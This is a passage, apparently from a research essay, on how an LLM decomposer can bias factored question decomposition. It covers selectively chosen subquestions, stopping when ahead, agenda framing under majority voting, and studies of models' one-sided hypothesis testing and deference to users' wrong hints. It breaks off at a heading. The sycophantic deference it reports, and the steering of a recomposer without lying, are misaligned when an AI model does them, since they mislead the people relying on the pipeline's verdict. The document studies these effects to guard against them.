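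That changes if the decomposer already knows the answer. In Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a "clever arguer" is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can't lie to the buyer, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who knows how the arguer chose his statements should also consider what else he would have mentioned if it were true. Similarly, a decomposer that had seen the server logs might ask about the other servers whenever the answer helped its case. If it didn't ask, a reader who knew this could infer that those servers had failed.

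Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, stress this difference between withholding information and never looking for it. A listener can treat withheld information as bad news, but can't draw that conclusion if the other side doesn't have the information either. A decomposer is usually between knowing the subanswers and being ignorant of them. It hasn't seen them when it writes its first list of subquestions, though it may be able to guess some, and it knows more each time it revises the list.

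### A prosecutor who chooses the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a recomposer can be steered even if it reasons perfectly about everything it receives and knows that the decomposer is partial. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, which includes deciding "what questions to ask an expert witness", and must report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

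If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test incriminates | 30 | 30 | 60 |
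| Test clears | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts at that probability. (Without that assumption, the prosecutor could use a test that incriminates slightly fewer innocent people.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

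He can't do better than this. A rational judge won't convict a group in which the innocent outnumber the guilty, and there are only 30 guilty people, so the group can't be larger than 60. In general, if the prior probability of guilt is *p* and the judge needs a probability of at least *t* to convict, the largest share of defendants he can get convicted is *p*/*t*, here 0.3/0.5.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, for a total of 70 correct verdicts. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

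A judge who ignores how the prosecutor chose the test might assume it is an ordinary one that incriminates only 10% of innocent people. She would then expect 30 guilty and 7 innocent defendants in the incriminated group, so she would put the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty at 81%, when it is actually 50%. The limit of 60 convictions would no longer hold either, because she would convict all 100 defendants if the prosecutor switched to a test that incriminates everybody. The question "Did servers with the update fail?" is an example of such a test.

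The prosecutor's position is fairly close to a decomposer's, because he can't falsify or hide a result, just as a decomposer can't change what the answerer writes. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Passing every subanswer to the recomposer has a similar effect. But a prosecutor who must disclose results can still choose which tests to run.

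The comparison is imperfect because the judge knows how often the test incriminates innocent people, while a recomposer has to estimate from a subquestion's wording how likely each answer was under each possible cause. If it estimates badly, it is closer to the judge who ignores how the prosecutor chose the test, and the 60% limit offers little reassurance.

The rational judge is vulnerable because she has to choose between two verdicts. A fall in the probability of guilt doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since she was going to acquit anyway, but a rise to 50% wins him a conviction. If she reported a probability instead, and the prosecutor cared only about its average, he would gain nothing from any choice of test, because her beliefs would average 30% across defendants whatever he did. In the example, 60% of defendants end up at 50% and 40% at zero, which averages to 30%. That seems a good reason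 for a recomposer to report "50% likely" rather than "yes", although doing so protects only against selection that the recomposer has correctly allowed for.

### Stopping when ahead

A decomposer sees the subanswers before deciding whether to ask more questions, so it can favour one conclusion without planning a biased list. It can stop asking once the subanswers favour the update.

Suppose each answer is equally likely to count for or against the update, like a coin toss. If the decomposer always asks five questions, most of the answers favour the update half the time. Now let it stop as soon as the favourable answers are in the lead, with the same limit of five. Writing F for a favourable answer and U for an unfavourable one, it can stop after these sequences:

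- F, with probability 1/2
- UFF, with probability 1/8
- UFUFF or UUFFF, with probability 1/32 each

The total is 11/16, or 69%. In those cases the final record has a favourable majority, even though nobody has hidden or altered an answer. If there were no limit on the number of questions, the favourable answers would eventually take the lead with probability 1.

This misleads a recomposer that only counts which side has more answers, but not one that gives each answer its proper weight. The coin tosses provide no evidence about the cause, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

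The same is true when the answers are informative. Suppose the chance that an answer favours the update is 2/3 if the update was the cause and 1/3 if it wasn't. Each favourable answer then doubles the odds, and each unfavourable one halves them.

| Rule | Favourable majority if the update was the cause | Favourable majority if it wasn't | Likelihood ratio of a favourable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
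| Always ask five questions | 79% | 21% | 3.8 |
| Stop when ahead, at most five | 88% | 44% | 2 |

Stopping when ahead makes the recomposer more than twice as likely to see a majority against an innocent update. But that majority is always by one answer, whether the record is one to nil, two to one or three to two. Doubling or halving the odds for each answer therefore always gives 2 to 1, which is the correct odds for such a majority. A recomposer that sees only "most answers favour the update", and assumes the decomposer always asks five questions, would put the odds at 3.8 to 1. *Strategic Sample Selection* gives a medical example of the same trade-off. If the healthiest patients take a new treatment, good results become more likely but are weaker evidence that the treatment works.

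Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that the stopping rule doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. The rule and the full record together determine whether the decomposer stopped at that point, so the probability of stopping there, given the record, is 1 whether or not the update was the cause. This probability multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio equally and cancels. By the same reasoning, using earlier answers to choose the next question doesn't affect the ratio, provided the decomposer knew nothing about the cause beyond what is in the record.

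There is a proven limit on how badly stopping can mislead someone who weighs the evidence correctly. If the update wasn't the cause, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of its being the cause is at most 1 in 20, however the decomposer decides when to stop. Classical significance tests designed for a fixed amount of data lack this protection, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls optional stopping with such tests "cheating".

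These guarantees need probabilities that are fixed in advance and don't depend on the stopping rule. Hendriksen and colleagues warn against relying on the guarantees in high-stakes decisions when the probabilities were chosen partly for convenience. A language model recomposing subanswers usually has no explicit probabilities. It also needs the full record. Radhakrishnan and colleagues collect every answered subquestion at the end, so an unfavourable answer stays visible, but the decomposer can still remove a subquestion before it is answered.

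Even a recomposer that weighs everything correctly may reach the decomposer's preferred verdict more often than it would with full information. Brocas and Carrillo model a leader who gathers evidence one piece at a time, in full view of a decision-maker, and chooses when to stop. A committee chair does this by keeping a discussion going or calling a vote. If the decision-maker starts at probability *p*, the chance that she reaches an upper level *H* before falling to a lower level *L* is

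(*p* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

A leader who is willing to keep going almost indefinitely can make *L* close to zero, so his chance of success is about *p*/*H*. With a starting probability of 30% and a threshold of 50%, that is 60%, the same as the prosecutor's. The formula assumes that evidence is free and arrives in very small pieces. Under those conditions, choosing when to stop helps the leader as much as designing the whole test would.

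In an interview with USC Today, Brocas describes the best strategy as giving people enough information to reach a certain level of confidence and then stopping, because more information might lower that confidence. The article's example is a drug company that has to publish every study it runs. If the early trials show no short-term side effects, the company can decide not to run follow-up trials.

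The leader loses much of this advantage if the decision-maker can investigate for herself. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, he has to keep providing evidence until she thinks learning the truth is no longer worth the cost. For example, suppose she starts at 50% and would act in his favour at two-thirds. If she can't investigate, he succeeds 75% of the time, provided he gets little benefit from her cautious fallback option. If investigating costs her 15% of what that option is worth to her, he has to bring her to 90%, and succeeds only 56% of the time. She never investigates, because he gives her enough evidence that she doesn't need to. A recomposer that could easily send out its own subquestion might have a similar effect on a decomposer, but only if the decomposer anticipated it.

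Early stopping itself isn't the problem. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a system that samples answers to each small step of a task until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If there are two possible answers and a vote goes to the first with probability *q*, that answer wins with probability

*q*ᵏ / (*q*ᵏ + (1 − *q*)ᵏ)

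When *q* is 1/2, this is also 1/2 for any *k*, because the rule stops for whichever answer takes the lead. *EMS* (2026) saves calls in a majority vote differently, by stopping once the decision is settled. Both systems collect repeated votes on one question, which is simpler than choosing different subquestions, but a decomposer could follow the same principle. It should stop as readily when the evidence counts against its favoured answer as when the evidence supports it.

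### Equivalent questions, opposite verdicts

In the cases so far, the decomposer has influenced the result by leaving out information. If a pipeline settles each subquestion by majority vote, the decomposer can also influence the result by choosing between two lists of subquestions that contain the same information.

*Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) adapts an example from 1991, when the German parliament debated moving from Bonn to Berlin. In its version, a committee of three decides whether the parliament and the government should both move. Each institution has to be in one city or the other.

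| Member | Should parliament move? | Should the government move? | Should they be in the same city? | Should both move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

One way to break up the decision is to ask whether the parliament should move and whether the government should move. A majority says yes to each, so both should move. Another way is to ask whether the parliament should move and whether the two should be in the same city. This pair of questions is logically just as good, because answering yes to both also means that both institutions move. But a majority says no to the second question, so the same members, with the same views, conclude that the two shouldn't both move.

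*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) distinguishes two ways of handling such a case. A *premise-based* procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion, while a *conclusion-based* procedure takes a vote on the conclusion alone. Here the conclusion-based verdict is no, however anyone words the premises. But this procedure produces no collective view on the premises, so it lacks the intermediate steps that decomposition is meant to supply and can't show why the group reached its verdict.

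Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives an example of someone doing this deliberately. The chair of a central bank's board wants it to conclude that prices will rise, but two of the three members think they won't. He takes that question off the agenda and instead asks whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would mean inflation. The first member says yes to both. The second doesn't expect growth but agrees that it would mean inflation, and the third expects growth but doesn't think it would mean inflation. Each question passes by two votes to one, and together the answers imply that prices will rise.

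Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open and notes that the chair may sincerely believe inflation is coming. The result depends only on which questions the chair puts to the board.

A better voting rule won't fully solve this. Dietrich asks which rules would prevent an agenda setter from reversing any collective judgment, including judgments that are only implied by the group's other answers. With more than one issue to decide, the only such rules either always follow the same person or give the same result whatever anyone thinks. Weaker protections are possible, but for almost every agenda, a rule that combines some of them and also respects unanimous votes must always follow the same person.

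Cariani and colleagues propose that the group could adopt the complete set of views that the largest number of members share. The result doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the question, but this method can produce ties. In the Bonn example, all three members hold different sets of views, so the group must either leave the matter undecided or give one member priority.

AI pipelines use both kinds of vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples several complete chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote on their final answers, much like a conclusion-based procedure. Meyerson and colleagues used votes on every step to complete, without error, a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. Their method takes the division into steps as given, and requires the correct answer to each step to be at least as likely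 as any wrong one. An investigation into an outage often won't meet that condition, though a puzzle with known rules can.

Suppose an answerer has incomplete evidence and finds three accounts of the outage equally plausible:

- The update changed a timeout setting, and the change brought the service down.
- The update changed the setting, but a surge in traffic brought the service down.
- The update left the setting alone, but an engineer changed it by hand and brought the service down.

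The update is at fault only in the first account, so the probability that it is at fault is one third. The decomposer generates two subquestions, "Did the update change the timeout setting?" and "Did a change to the timeout setting bring the service down?" The answer to each is "yes" in two of the three accounts. If each subanswer is sampled in a separate call that picks one account at random, each subquestion gets a "yes" two thirds of the time. A recomposer that receives "yes" as the majority answer to both will conclude that the update was at fault.

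Taking more samples makes this worse. Both majorities are "yes" 55% of the time with three samples per subquestion and 83% of the time with 15. If the pipeline instead used 15 separate calls to ask whether the update caused the outage, a majority of the answers would be "yes" only 9% of the time.

The loss occurs when the pipeline reduces each two-thirds vote to a plain "yes". If it passed on the vote shares, the recomposer could at least work out that both statements are true together in one third to two thirds of the accounts. To find the actual share, it would need a call that considers both subquestions at once.

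## Whether language models pick questions that favour their own hypothesis

A decomposer can steer an answer through its choice of questions, but how often language models do this is a separate question. In the closest experiments, researchers give a model a hypothesis, or let it form one, and record which tests it runs or what it searches for. The experiments borrow heavily from psychology, where researchers have long disagreed about when a choice of question is biased.

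### Confirmation bias and positive testing

*Confirmation bias* is a tendency to look for or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Positive testing* means checking cases where a hypothesis predicts that something will happen. Suppose an engineer thinks that the servers that failed on Tuesday are exactly the ones that received Monday's update. The subquestion "Did servers with the update fail?" is a positive test, and "Did servers without the update also fail?" is a negative test.

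Psychologists often treated a preference for positive tests as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), arguing that a positive test can be the one most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong. It depends on how the hypothesis is wrong:

| What really happened | Can a positive test refute the engineer? | Can a negative test? |
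|---|---|---|
| Every server failed | No | Yes |
| Only some of the updated servers failed, and no others | Yes | No |
| Some updated servers failed, and so did some others | Yes | Yes |
| None of the updated servers failed, but some others did | Yes, every time | Yes |

The engineer doesn't know which row is true, but can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 servers have the update, 100 servers failed, and 60 servers are in both groups. Then 40 updated servers survived and 40 servers without the update failed. A positive test has a 40 in 100 chance of finding a counterexample, while a negative test has a 40 in 900 chance, or about 4%. In general, if a fraction *t* of cases have the property in question and the hypothesis picks out the same fraction, then

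*P*(positive test refutes) = *P*(negative test refutes) × (1 − *t*) / *t*

Here *t* is 0.1, so positive tests are nine times as likely as negative tests to refute the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha think these conditions are common, because people mostly investigate fairly rare things, such as a disease, and seldom take seriously a hypothesis that predicts far too many or far too few cases.

The conditions are far from met when every server in the building goes down. Only a tenth of the failed servers then have the update, and checking updated servers will never reveal that the others failed too. But the engineer could also start from the failures and ask, "Did the servers that failed have the update?" Klayman and Ha count this as positive testing too, since it examines cases known to have the property. In this example, nine out of ten such checks would find a failed server without the update.

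Whether a list is biased therefore depends on how likely the subquestions that mention the favoured answer are to produce evidence against it if it is wrong. A reviewer can't show bias just by counting those subquestions.

### How people choose interview questions

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978), Snyder and Swann reported the best-known experiments on how people choose questions to test a hypothesis. They asked 58 students to prepare to interview another student and find out how well she matched a description. Half the students received a description of an extravert, and the other half received one of an introvert. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Raters had already identified 11 that people would typically ask someone they knew to be an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Another 10 suited a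 known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?" The other five were neutral.

The students who were testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and those testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. This preference persisted in further experiments. In one, some students learned that only 7 of the 30 members of the woman's sorority were extraverts, while others learned that 23 were. The first group rated her as less likely to be an extravert but chose much the same questions. In another, Snyder and Swann offered $25 for the most informative set of questions, which also made no detectable difference. Only two of the 30 students chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and one of those two was given the money.

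The choice of questions also affected the answers. When 40 students carried out their interviews, judges who heard only the answers rated the people interviewed to test for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic. The judges didn't know which hypothesis each interviewer was testing.

Klayman and Ha accept that these students chose poor questions, but don't blame positive testing. An introvert who is asked how to liven up a party will usually suggest something, so the answer does little to distinguish introverts from extraverts. Some of the other questions were loaded, such as the one asking what makes it hard to open up to people, which presupposes that it is hard. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test of introversion, but an extravert can easily answer no.

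The list offered to the students may therefore have made them look worse than they were. Klayman and Ha report that in later studies, including several by Trope and Bassok, people chose reasonably *diagnostic* questions when they had the opportunity, meaning questions that introverts and extraverts would tend to answer differently. They still preferred questions whose answer would be yes if the hypothesis was right. Sacchi (2014) reviewed this kind of research much later and also concluded that interviewers generally ask about features that fit their expectations.

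The students in the original experiments had no stake in the hypothesis, and many had no reason to believe it, but being told to test for extraversion was enough to make them choose questions that favoured it. Similarly, "Did Monday's update cause Tuesday's outage?" names only one possible cause, so a model decomposing it might ask mostly about the update even if the manager expressed no opinion. A tester who looks for bias by changing the manager's hint and comparing the lists of subquestions could miss this, because the question names the update every time.

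A reader of the finished interview may not notice the slant either. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded four women answering both the extravert and the introvert questions, then played parts of the recordings to male students. The students judged the same women more extraverted after the extravert questions and more introverted after the introvert ones, whether they heard the questions, the answers or both. Students who heard only the questions rated the questions' bias at 5.2 out of 7 on average. Those who also heard the answers rated it at 4.4, and detected no more bias than students who heard no recording. Someone checking a decomposition usually sees the subquestions and subanswers together, which may make a slanted list harder to recognise.

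### Discovering a hidden rule

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested language models on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, he told them whether it fitted. Someone who guesses "going up by two" might try 6, 8, 10 and hear "yes". The rule was any three increasing numbers, so every set that goes up by two fits it. Only a set that doesn't go up by two, such as 2, 4, 7, can show that the guess is too narrow.

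The version for language models uses many hidden rules, such as "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. The model states its current guess, proposes three numbers, learns whether they fit, and repeats this for 45 rounds. Jhaveri and colleagues call a test *compatible* if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess and *incompatible* if they don't. They measure confirmation bias with the ratio

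*I*:*C* = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

counting only the tests up to the model's first correct guess, if it makes one. A lower ratio means more confirmatory testing. Among Wason's 29 participants, those whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

The study tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with reasoning on and off. Without special instructions, all eleven ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and they found the hidden rule in 6% to 73% of 80 games. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

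That correlation doesn't mean the ratio is a good measure of how well a model investigates. When the Qwen3 models used thinking mode, they solved more games with a lower ratio:

| Model | Games solved, thinking off | Games solved, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

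For Qwen3-32B, incompatible tests fell from a third of all tests to about an eighth. The model still seems to have learned more from its tests with thinking on. With thinking off, its first guess, made before any tests, was right in 22.5% of games, and testing added only 10 percentage points. With thinking on, its first guess was right in 15% of games, and testing added 26 points. Testing added nothing for GPT-4o, which solved 11% of games, all on its first guess.

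One possible explanation is that thinking helps a model interpret the results, even though its tests are more one-sided. Positive tests can also expose some wrong guesses, as Klayman and Ha point out. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, so a wrong guess is more likely to be too narrow.

### Instructions borrowed from studies of people

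Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that had helped people with Wason's puzzle. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine three numbers that are opposite in that respect, and test whether they still fit the rule. *Dual-Goal* calls sets that fit the hidden rule "DAX" and sets that don't "MED", and asks the model to discover a rule for each. The model can then use its preference for positive tests to look for examples of MED, which would otherwise be negative tests of the DAX rule.

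These instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six models that ran in thinking mode. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to 61% and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.54, while Dual-Goal raised them to 60% and 0.77. For models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by about 6 points on average, but Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6.

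Models can also learn the habit through training. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, it solved 64% of games without the instruction. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no clear improvement on that puzzle after similar training.

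A smaller experiment suggests another remedy. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. With thinking on and no special instruction, the models' ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, much higher than in the main game. Think-in-Opposites raised the ratios further, but it improved success by 2 points or less for the two larger models and by 9 for the smallest. These games allowed only four tests, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable with those from the main game. Still, the one-sided testing may arise partly because the model is working from only one hypothesis. Asking a decomposer to list several possible causes of the outage before it writes any subquestions would be an easy way to address that.

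### Searching with a wrong answer in mind

In the rule puzzle, a model makes its own guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a user supplies a wrong guess. They generated small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents are first-hand records that support the correct author, three are later records that name someone else, and the rest are irrelevant.

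An AI agent could search a document collection and open any document to read it in full. Each search returned up to three titles with short extracts, and the agent could take up to eight actions before answering. In one version, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user also said they believed the answer was a certain author, who was in fact the wrong one, but that they were unsure and wanted the agent to check. Xiao and Yu ran both versions on 200 document collections for each model, and recorded whether the agent retrieved and opened any document that supported the correct author.

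The table shows how much the wrong hint reduced accuracy, retrieval and reading, in percentage points. A negative number means an increase. The last column shows how often the agent gave the wrong author in runs where it had opened evidence for the correct one, first without the hint and then with it.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving opposing evidence | Fall in opening it | Wrong author after opening it |
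|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% → 0% |

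When the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, went wrong, it was mainly because they had not retrieved the opposing evidence. Sol found some in 75.5% of runs without the hint but only 34.5% with it. When Sol opened that evidence, it never went along with the user's wrong answer. A biased set of subquestions would affect an otherwise competent recomposer in much the same way.

The other affected models failed in different ways. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its search results but often didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually read it but still answered wrongly more often than without the hint. The three remaining models, all from Anthropic, showed no detectable harm. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results are precise enough that an effect larger than 5 points in either direction is unlikely. Xiao and Yu also tested a tenth model, Fable 5, but left it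 out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.

### Why the searches were one-sided

With the wrong hint, Luna included the suggested author's name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and Sol did so in 68%, up from 15%. The search tool matches keywords, so queries that include a name tend to return documents that mention it. The share of Luna's searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%.

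It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a preference for the user's answer. The user asked the agent to check a name, and searching for that name is a natural way to do so. That search is also a positive test, and it misleads here because the collection contains documents that favour the wrong author. A search tool that handled meaning better might have returned documents on both sides for the same query, so the effect on retrieval could be smaller with other tools. Even so, the agents did not try a second, more neutral query often enough to correct the problem.

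Xiao and Yu point out that the hint may also have worked because models treat users as reliable or tend to agree with them. When the user suggested the correct author instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. Following a user's suggestion is often sensible, and an agent that did so without any attachment to the hypothesis would show the same pattern.

A model's own hypothesis had a smaller and less consistent effect. In another version, the user gave no hint but asked the agent to state an initial hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points from the no-hint baseline, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point improvement was statistically reliable. This should be somewhat reassuring about decomposers that lean towards an answer without being told to, but it is a weak test of this because a model has no real basis for a belief about a fictional author.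 A decomposer trained on thousands of accounts of botched software updates might be less likely to revise its first guess.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents either a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end or an equally long record of neutral searches. After the dead end, eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven of them, the switching rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 points, but Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after the neutral record. Telling the agent that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. A decomposer that has already asked several questions about the update may likewise keep asking about it, even with little reason left to suspect it.

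### Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence

Xiao and Yu also tested two short instructions on six of the models, with the wrong hint still in place. One told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points relative to the wrong hint alone.

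| Model | Accuracy, told to search against its hypothesis | Opening opposing evidence, same instruction | Accuracy, told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

With the first instruction, Sol recovered nearly all of the 42 points it had lost. The second instruction was less effective for every model that benefited. One likely reason is that it covers only candidates the agent has already seen, so it can't help if the search never found the correct author.

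GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more opposing evidence. It had already been finding that evidence, so the instruction presumably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate. The results don't explain why, but they show that the amount of contrary evidence a model collects is a poor way to judge an instruction. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and a pipeline's developer would need to check how the instruction affects final answers from the model they use.

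### From tests and searches to subquestions

Neither study asked a model to write subquestions for someone else to answer. Their findings on how models choose what to find out carry over best. A number test, a search query and a subquestion all determine which facts can inform the conclusion, and some models choose number tests and search queries one-sidedly. Those models would probably write one-sided subquestions too, particularly after a user had suggested an answer.

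The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because the search results depended partly on keyword matching. That matters in a decomposition only if the answerer uses a similar tool. An answerer that relies on its own knowledge or on a supplied document can give the same answer whether or not the subquestion repeats the manager's suspicion. It may still accept a premise contained in the subquestion, but that problem comes from how the subquestion is worded.

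Timing could strengthen or weaken this bias. In the rule puzzle, a model sees the result of each test before it chooses another, so a surprising answer can change its approach. A decomposer writes its first list of subquestions before it has any subanswers to correct it. But writing a whole list at once may encourage it to cover several possibilities, as the list of candidate rules seemed to do for the Qwen3 models.

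The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests doesn't transfer directly to subquestions. Any three numbers either fit a stated rule or break it, but "What else changed between those two times?" has no answer that the update hypothesis clearly predicts. A tester could instead estimate how much the answerer's reply would differ if the update hypothesis were true rather than one of its rivals. That takes more judgement, but it doesn't penalise positive tests that could easily refute the favoured answer.

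Some models in the search experiment read the opposing evidence and still answered wrongly. A single agent there saw the hint, chose the queries, read the documents and gave the answer. In factored decomposition, the answerer doesn't see the hint, so this failure would mostly occur in the recomposer, which sees the original question, and better subquestions wouldn't fix it.

The choice of model also matters a lot. The rule-discovery study used models from 2024 and 2025, while the search study used several from 2026 and found effects ranging from no detectable harm to a loss of 43.5 points. A company that replaces one decomposer with another could introduce or remove a serious bias without changing its prompts.

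## What answering subquestions in isolated contexts prevents

In factored decomposition, the manager's remark "I think it was the update" never reaches the answerer. The argument for isolating the answerer starts from this fact:

1. The answerer can't see the cue that might bias it, in this case the manager's remark.
2. Its subanswers therefore can't depend on the cue.
3. The recomposer builds the final answer from the subanswers, so the final answer can't depend on the cue either.

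A developer can read the input to each call to the answerer and confirm that the remark isn't in it. But the remark may still affect the subanswers by shaping the subquestions. Isolation guarantees only that the remark has no further effect on a subanswer once the subquestion is fixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hypothesize that biasing features will have less influence on the reasoning "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features".

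The third step can fail even if every subquestion is neutral and every subanswer is true, because the remark may also affect selection or recomposition.

### How a subquestion can carry the cue

A subquestion can pass on the manager's opinion without the words "I think". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards an answer asserted in their context, whether or not the context presents it as the user's belief. A decomposer that leaves out the manager's name and asserts that the update was at fault may therefore influence the answerer about as much as the manager would.

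The cue can also influence the answer through text that never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 problems on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

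They chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer, so some of this effect would probably appear with any text that argues for that answer. The effect usually built up gradually, and a reviewer could seldom have removed it by deleting one sentence. The same could be true of a list of slightly slanted subquestions.

### Why not just tell the model to ignore the cue?

Telling a model to disregard the manager's opinion takes fewer calls than isolation, but it may not remove the bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 60 disputes, each with an account from both sides, and labelled one account as the user's. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference towards the user's side by 9.3 units on a log-odds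 scale, where zero would mean the labels made no difference. Asking it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a bias of between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 against the user.

The researchers also gave a model questions about decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, along with a copy of each question that left out the person's race and gender. Both versions were in the same conversation, and they told the model to consider only the copy. Its answers no longer detectably favoured any group. However, they were further than its answers to the original question alone from the ones it gave when it hadn't seen the person's race and gender. A model apparently can't reproduce the answer it would have given without a fact that is still in its context.

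A separate context avoids this problem, and many current systems provide one. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the tools that let a main agent hand tasks to subagents with isolated contexts. In the system described in *Hermes* (2026), the lowest-level subagents never see the original problem, only the task that the delegating agent wrote for them. But the delegating agent keeps the conversation, and in its last step it is prompted to update its "current best answer" using the subagents' reports. Isolation protects the subagents from whatever made that answer look best, but it doesn't protect the agent that writes their tasks and reads their reports.

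### The 2023 experiments

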